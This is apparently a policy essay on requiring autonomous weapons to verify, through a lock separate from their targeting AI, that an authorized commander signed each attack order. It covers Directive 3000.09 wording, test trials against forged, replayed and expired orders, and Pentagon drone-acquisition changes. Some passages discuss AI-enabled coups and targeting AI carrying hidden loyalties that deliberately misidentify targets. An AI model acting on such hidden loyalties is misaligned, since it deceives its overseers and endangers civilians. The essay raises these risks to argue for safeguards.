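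Musandu (2014), in *Humanitarian Algorithms*, describes the governor as a "bottleneck" on lethal impulses that the machine has already generated. He proposes a stricter design, in which a weapon could begin an attack only after completely verifying that the attack complied with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the ethics of the weapon's owner. But he assumes that a machine can complete such a verification, which is the hardest part.

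Arkin's approach is reasonable for rules that a machine can check by measurement, such as a ban on attacks within 200 meters of listed hospitals. Proportionality is different because it compares expected civilian harm with military advantage. Suppose two civilians are standing near a launcher. Destroying the launcher might save a bomber crew that night, or it might achieve nothing because headquarters has just called off the raid. The munition's camera would show the same scene in both cases.

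A commander can make part of that judgment beforehand. The order could forbid an attack if the munition detects anyone within 50 meters of the launcher. Blycha and colleagues call this kind of instruction "judgment written in advance". The machine then has to detect people, which it may do badly, but it does not have to weigh their lives against the value of the target. In the signed-order design, something like Arkin's governor would be most useful for enforcing extra limits that a responsible person has chosen.

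### Orders from the top

The lawfulness of the whole operation is even harder to check, because the person giving an illegal order may have every signature the lock requires. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, especially when the agents exercise government power. Otherwise, officials could replace people who might refuse an illegal order with "AI henchmen" that would carry it out.

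Deciding how much legal judgment to leave to software is difficult. An AI that refused every doubtful order would sometimes block lawful attacks, and an enemy could learn to provoke those refusals. The Pentagon would also resist refusals designed by a private supplier, given its dispute with Anthropic. Human soldiers are obliged to refuse only orders that are clearly illegal, and a similar threshold would be more realistic for a machine. In less obvious cases, the AI could hold the order and refer it to an officer outside the chain that issued it, which would take time but leave the decision to a person.

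*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the most extreme case, in which AI replaces the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup would otherwise need. Its proposals include requiring military AI to follow the law, auditing it for hidden loyalties, and buying it from several suppliers. The paper also recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

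The signed-order design could help with that last proposal. Different commands could hold the keys for different groups of weapons, and each delegation could limit how many weapons are in use at once. A general would then need other generals' cooperation to use the whole force. This would work less well against a president, who commands all of them and can replace those who refuse. Congress could require a signature from someone outside the President's control for certain domestic uses of autonomous weapons, though a president would probably object on constitutional grounds.

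The audits would still be necessary, because a signature check cannot detect a hidden instruction in the AI that selects targets. With a valid order to search for launchers, that AI could deliberately misidentify something else as a launcher. Keeping the lock separate from the AI would at least confine the attack to the authorized area and time.

An official who could change the weapons' trusted keys alone could decide whose orders the weapons accept, however many signatures each order required. Changing the trusted keys or the lock's software should therefore require approval from several people who do not all report to the same superior, and an outside office should receive a record of every change.

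## Writing an authorization check into weapons acquisition rules

The Pentagon could add a few sentences to Directive 3000.09 requiring autonomous weapons to check who authorized an attack, and the Deputy Secretary could sign the change in a day. It would be harder to apply the rule to drones that troops buy and use within weeks, and to keep a later Secretary from removing it.

### Where the rule would fit

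Paragraph 1.2.a(2) of the January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 requires designers to protect weapons against tampering and against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". A rule on checking whether orders are authorized should be a separate paragraph under 1.2.a, not another item in the same list. The list calls for "appropriate" features, so a program office could argue that no check was appropriate for its weapon. A separate paragraph would avoid that argument and would also cover weapons exempt from senior review. It would still apply under an urgent-need waiver, because the waiver covers only paragraph 1.2.c and Section 4.

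Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) needs a smaller change. It requires engagements to stay within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it read "intentions and authority", a captain's intention would no longer be enough to satisfy it when only a general may authorize the attack.

The senior officials would then need something to verify at each gate. In plain words, the two new criteria could read:

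- **Before formal development:** The system is designed to refuse any engagement unless a check separate from its target-selection software confirms that an authorized person ordered it and that it stays within that person's authority, using information no older than the delegating commander allows.
- **Before fielding:** Realistic tests, including jamming and misuse by people with valid logins, have shown that the system refuses forged, expired, canceled and out-of-scope orders and accepts valid ones, at rates set before testing began.

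The delegating commander sets the age limit so that the officer under scrutiny cannot.

The Under Secretary for Policy could act more quickly by issuing guidance that "unauthorized parties" includes anyone who exceeds their authority. But that reading stretches the text, and the next under secretary could withdraw the guidance without changing the directive.

### From the directive to the weapon

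Engineers work from a requirements document and companies from a contract, so the rule requiring an authorization check has to appear in both. For the Army's hypothetical loitering munition, the requirements document would list the kinds of order the munition must refuse, the longest acceptable delay and how long it must work without a communications link. Paragraph 2.3.c already requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the non-AI parts of these weapons. The authorization check would be ordinary, non-AI software, so the Under Secretary could set common requirements for it across the services.

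The contract would require the company to deliver a lock that reads the government's order format, give testers the lock's source code and interface documents, and keep no key of its own. It would also bar the company from updating the lock without government approval, which NSPM-11 arguably already requires.

The Army should include these requirements in the first contract. In a 2023 Pentagon survey, programs reported that adding open interfaces to existing weapons was expensive because they had to pay for redesign and the rights to interface data. An authorization lock added later would probably incur the same costs.

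After testing, an official outside the program would certify one exact version of the lock. Paragraph 3.c of the directive requires tests of later software changes to ensure they have not degraded "critical safety features". The certificate should list the lock as one of those features, so the program could not update the munition's software without testing the lock again.

### What testers would measure

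| Trial | Correct response | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forges a signature or alters a signed order | Refuse | Number of orders accepted |
| Someone uses an expired order and sets the munition's clock back | Refuse | Number accepted; size of the clock error |
| A captain orders an attack reserved for a general | Refuse and refer to the general | Number accepted; time to reach the general |
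| Someone copies a used order to a second munition | Refuse | Number accepted |
| A general cancels an order while the link is jammed | Disarm once the cancellation list is too old | Longest time the order stays usable |
| A commander gives a valid order under jamming | Accept | Share wrongly refused; seconds added |

Testers can run most of these trials on a bench, without flying or destroying a munition. If they send 3,000 forged orders and the lock accepts none, they can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than one in 1,000 orders of that kind. They would need 59 trials without a wrongful refusal to show with the same confidence that the lock accepts at least 95% of valid orders under jamming, and 299 to show that it accepts at least 99%.

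These figures are little help in predicting how the authorization check would hold up against a clever attacker. A single coding error might let through every order of one unusual type, and testing with 3,000 ordinary forgeries would never reveal it. Testers therefore also need a team of specialists who try to defeat the check using the design documents and some valid logins. The directive already requires repeated cyber testing, but it does not require testers to play the part of an officer who exceeds his authority.

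The officials would have to set the passing scores before the trials, or a program's managers could decide under pressure afterward that its results were good enough. They would also have to find someone independent to run the trials, which will be harder with a smaller operational testing office.

### How well the Pentagon followed two earlier mandates

For about 30 years the Pentagon has encouraged or required programs to use a **modular open systems approach**, which means building weapons from replaceable parts with standard connections. The U.S. Code's *Weapon Systems Development and Related Matters* now requires this approach "to the maximum extent practicable" in major programs that pass Milestone A or B after 1 January 2019, and in other acquisition programs.

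GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) examined 20 programs, nine major programs and 11 on the faster middle tier. Fourteen reported using the approach to at least some extent, and the others cited obstacles such as cost and time. None of the 20 had formally analyzed its costs and benefits, because department policy did not explicitly require it. Most had left key elements out of their planning documents. The military departments had not worked out what staff and money the approach needed.

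Fourteen of 20 is a fair result for a requirement with such a large exception, but the programs were reporting on themselves, and "at least some extent" is a weak standard. The Pentagon's policy also did not explain how the requirement applied to middle-tier programs, even though the statute covers them. Corrections have been slow. GAO reported that the Army updated its guide in October 2025, while the Air Force expected to finish its own by March 2027, more than eight years after the statutory date.

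The second mandate, which concerns M-code, is technically closer to an authorization check. M-code is an encrypted military GPS signal that resists jamming and protects receivers against false signals. GAO's *GPS Modernization* (2024) explains that Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money after fiscal 2017 on GPS equipment that could not receive M-code, unless the Secretary waived the rule.

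Development of the receiver cards fell behind schedule, and the Pentagon issued waivers for hundreds of types of weapon system. In September 2024, almost seven years after the deadline, the first generation of cards was only approaching its final series of tests. About 700 types of weapon system will eventually need the cards.

Waivers became routine because the condition took effect before anyone could meet it, and the military could hardly stop buying GPS receivers. Congress could avoid this by waiting to withhold money until a standard lock has passed its tests, and by making each waiver expire.

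The M-code delay would also affect the lock directly. Many weapons get their time and position from GPS, so an enemy who can feed a munition false signals might make an expired order appear current or a target outside the search area appear to be inside it. A lock on a weapon without M-code would need another trustworthy clock and a way to detect false position data.

Both mandates suggest that wording matters less than requiring someone to verify the result. A law on authorization checks should omit "to the maximum extent practicable", specify the test a weapon must pass, and state that it applies to fast-track purchases. Even then, a program could comply only on paper, as the Air Force did by setting the Minuteman code to eight zeros.

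### Who could undo the rule

| Route | Who can undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | It could disappear at any annual review |
| Acquisition regulation | Acquisition officials, usually after public notice | They can approve deviations, and many prototype deals fall outside it |
| Contract clause | The Pentagon and the company together | The Pentagon can choose not to enforce it |
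| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto | Vague wording or a broad waiver can empty it |
| Condition on funds | Congress, or the Secretary if the law allows waivers | Waivers can become routine, and a one-year condition lapses |

The directive is the best place to start because it applies no matter how the Pentagon buys a weapon, and officials can revise it quickly to correct mistakes. Being easy to revise also makes it the weakest protection against a Secretary who finds the check inconvenient.

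An acquisition regulation would put a standard clause into thousands of contracts, but the Pentagon buys many drones through "other transaction" agreements, which mostly fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. A clause in an individual agreement could cover those purchases one product at a time. It would bind the company, but the rule is mainly meant to restrain military officers, and a company would struggle to enforce it against its customer.

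Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that its proposed legal minimum would help the military manage operational risk and preserve effectiveness. An authorization check could attract support for similar reasons, because a general who reserves the authority to approve attacks near towns wants munitions to stay within that limit, regardless of the general's views on regulation.

A statute combined with a condition on funds would be the hardest to undo. The statute would state the duty, and the condition would give the officials who release the money a reason to ask for the lock's certificate. Congress could add both to a later defense bill, since the known parts of the fiscal 2027 text contain nothing like them. It would make sense for the Defense Department to put the rule in the directive first and test it on two or three weapons, and for Congress then to write the parts that worked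 into law.

### Who buys uncrewed weapons now

The 2023 directive assumes that a military service develops a weapon over several years and submits it twice for review. In 2026 Hegseth began moving much of this work out of the services.

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) created a single manager for uncrewed weapons on 29 June. The manager has authority over small and medium aerial drones, most uncrewed boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems, and software for autonomy and swarming, but not over existing major programs. The manager reports to the Deputy Secretary and decides when programs pass their milestones, a decision usually made by a service or the under secretary for acquisition.

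The manager also sets safety certification standards, oversees operational testing, decides when a system is ready for mass production, and can halt fielding. These powers would make it easy to introduce an authorization check. The manager enforces common technical standards, including one for the messages that control uncrewed systems, and could add a signed-order format to them that would apply to most new American drones.

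The same concentration of power is a risk, because the official who must deliver drones quickly also decides whether they are safe enough. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, so the senior review still applies. It lists three of the four officials who take part in senior reviews as members of the executive board. The fourth, the under secretary for policy, receives the review requests but is not on the list. However, the Deputy Secretary can add members, and the manager must coordinate changes in autonomy policy with the under secretary's office.

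Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it would have "service-like authorities", meaning it could buy and develop equipment, powers that combatant commands mostly lack. Hegseth promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. The Pentagon wants to establish the command by 1 October 2027, which requires legislation.

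The November memo setting deadlines required the project's staff to discuss the proposed acquisition powers with Congress by 31 December. If Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", as Vincent quotes it. Funding is another obstacle, because the start-up money is to come from a budget reconciliation bill that may not pass, as Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

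Project Agincourt's leaders have promised to judge success by how quickly a battlefield problem gets a working solution, not by "paperwork milestones", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". A lock that enforces exact limits fits that call for precision, but a program office judged on speed could easily treat the lock's certificate as more paperwork.

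Counter-drone weapons have their own fast track. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes. The Pentagon's summary, reproduced in *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), gives the details:

- Lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
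- The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials should use interim or conditional approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office.

*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, required officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction also removed a line giving a deputy general counsel a role in coordinating fielding reviews. An official who rejected a counter-drone gun because its lock had failed a test would have to explain the rejection in writing, but the summary describes no similar duty for an official who approved a gun without a lock. The memo does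 not authorize anyone to break the law, so a statutory check would have more force here than a directive.

### Whether the rule would reach fast purchases

The first gate would often not apply to drones that units buy from a catalog, because these drones may never have had the preliminary design review that leads to it. The second gate should apply to them, since it covers every purchasing route. The fielding criterion would therefore be the main check on weapons that need senior review.

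Most counter-drone weapons are exempt from senior review, so a rule that appeared only in the senior review criteria would miss a large share of the autonomous weapons the Pentagon is now buying fastest. Only the separate paragraph under 1.2.a would cover the exempt weapons.

Paragraph 2.9 of the directive gives the detailed duties on design, testing and training to the service secretaries, the commander of special operations forces, and the directors of defense agencies. Other combatant commanders have duties mainly about how they use weapons. If the new Autonomous Warfare Command starts developing drones, the directive's general policy would apply to it, but nobody there would clearly have to build and test the lock. In that case, the next version of the directive should add the command's leader to paragraph 2.9.

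A lock need not slow acquisition if the Pentagon certifies one standard design and reuses it. The counter-drone memo encourages officials to rely on earlier approvals and test data, so a new gun with an approved lock would need tests only of how the two work together. But a flaw in a shared lock would affect every weapon that used it, and GAO raises a similar concern that open interfaces may help adversaries find vulnerabilities.

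### Objections to a mandate

Nearly all the delay from the check would come from finding an officer to sign, because a small computer can verify a signature in well under a second. Commanders may worry that delaying an attack would lead to deaths. If the rules of engagement already require that officer's approval, the lock adds little more than the time to enter the order. For sudden threats, commanders can sign standing orders in advance. The Pentagon might also allow an emergency override, with tight limits to keep troops from using it routinely. For example, the override could permit only defensive fire for 30 minutes and automatically send a report to a higher headquarters.

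Lost communications are a more serious difficulty. A munition can check a stored order without a link, but if a unit is cut off for a week, its delegations may expire when it most needs to fight. Longer delegations would help, but they would also give a dishonest officer more time to misuse one. The acquisition rule should require a lock that lets senior commanders choose how long delegations last, rather than set one duration for every unit. The lock should also let them name successors in case an enemy destroys their headquarters.

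The new command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or destroying enemy equipment with weapons that cost less, so the price of any part added to a cheap drone matters. If a secure chip added $20 to a $2,000 drone, the price would rise by 1%, or $6 million for 300,000 drones. Distributing keys, training troops and testing would probably cost more than the chips. Custom hardware can also create supply problems. The GPS program depends on special chips from one manufacturer that is phasing out their production, so the Pentagon planned to buy nearly a million of them in advance.

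For the cheapest drones, the lock could be in the control station, which might serve hundreds of them, as long as each drone accepted commands only from its own station. The Pentagon could also begin by requiring the lock only on weapons that choose their own targets, leaving out small drones that a person flies all the way to the target.

A lock that enforces limits set by the president and subordinate commanders makes their orders more effective. Presidents may object that Congress cannot interfere with their command of the military, but such a lock does not do so, and NSPM-11 already calls for AI that respects the chain of command. The objection would be stronger if Congress required a signature from someone outside that chain, so lawmakers should keep any such rule separate in case a court strikes it down.

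Converted weapons are harder to cover. A unit with its own budget could strap explosives to a surveillance drone or load software that lets an operator-controlled drone pick targets. The directive bans unapproved uses, but commanders can enforce the ban only if they know what the unit has done. The Pentagon could make conversion harder by building the check into its autonomy software, so that the autonomous mode would not start without a signed order, though a skilled soldier could still install other software.

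The targeting software that Bondar and Mande of CSIS want to count as a weapon raises a related problem. If a targeting network had its own key and could sign orders to 500 drones, every drone's lock would accept any order the network signed. The rule should therefore let software pass on or narrow a commander's order but never issue a new one or widen it.

The best objection is that the people being checked would control the keys. The Defense Department would buy the locks, test them, issue the keys and grant the waivers. The National Security Agency already supplies encryption keys to the military, but it is part of the same department. Under the planned command, one four-star officer might choose a drone, approve its lock and later order the attack that the lock is supposed to check.

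Congress could separate some of these jobs by barring any commander who orders attacks from managing the keys for those weapons. It could also require the department to report every change of the top-level keys to the defense committees within a few days, and give GAO access to the logs. A Secretary determined to misuse the weapons could still replace the key managers with loyal ones, and the committees might learn of it too late to prevent an attack.
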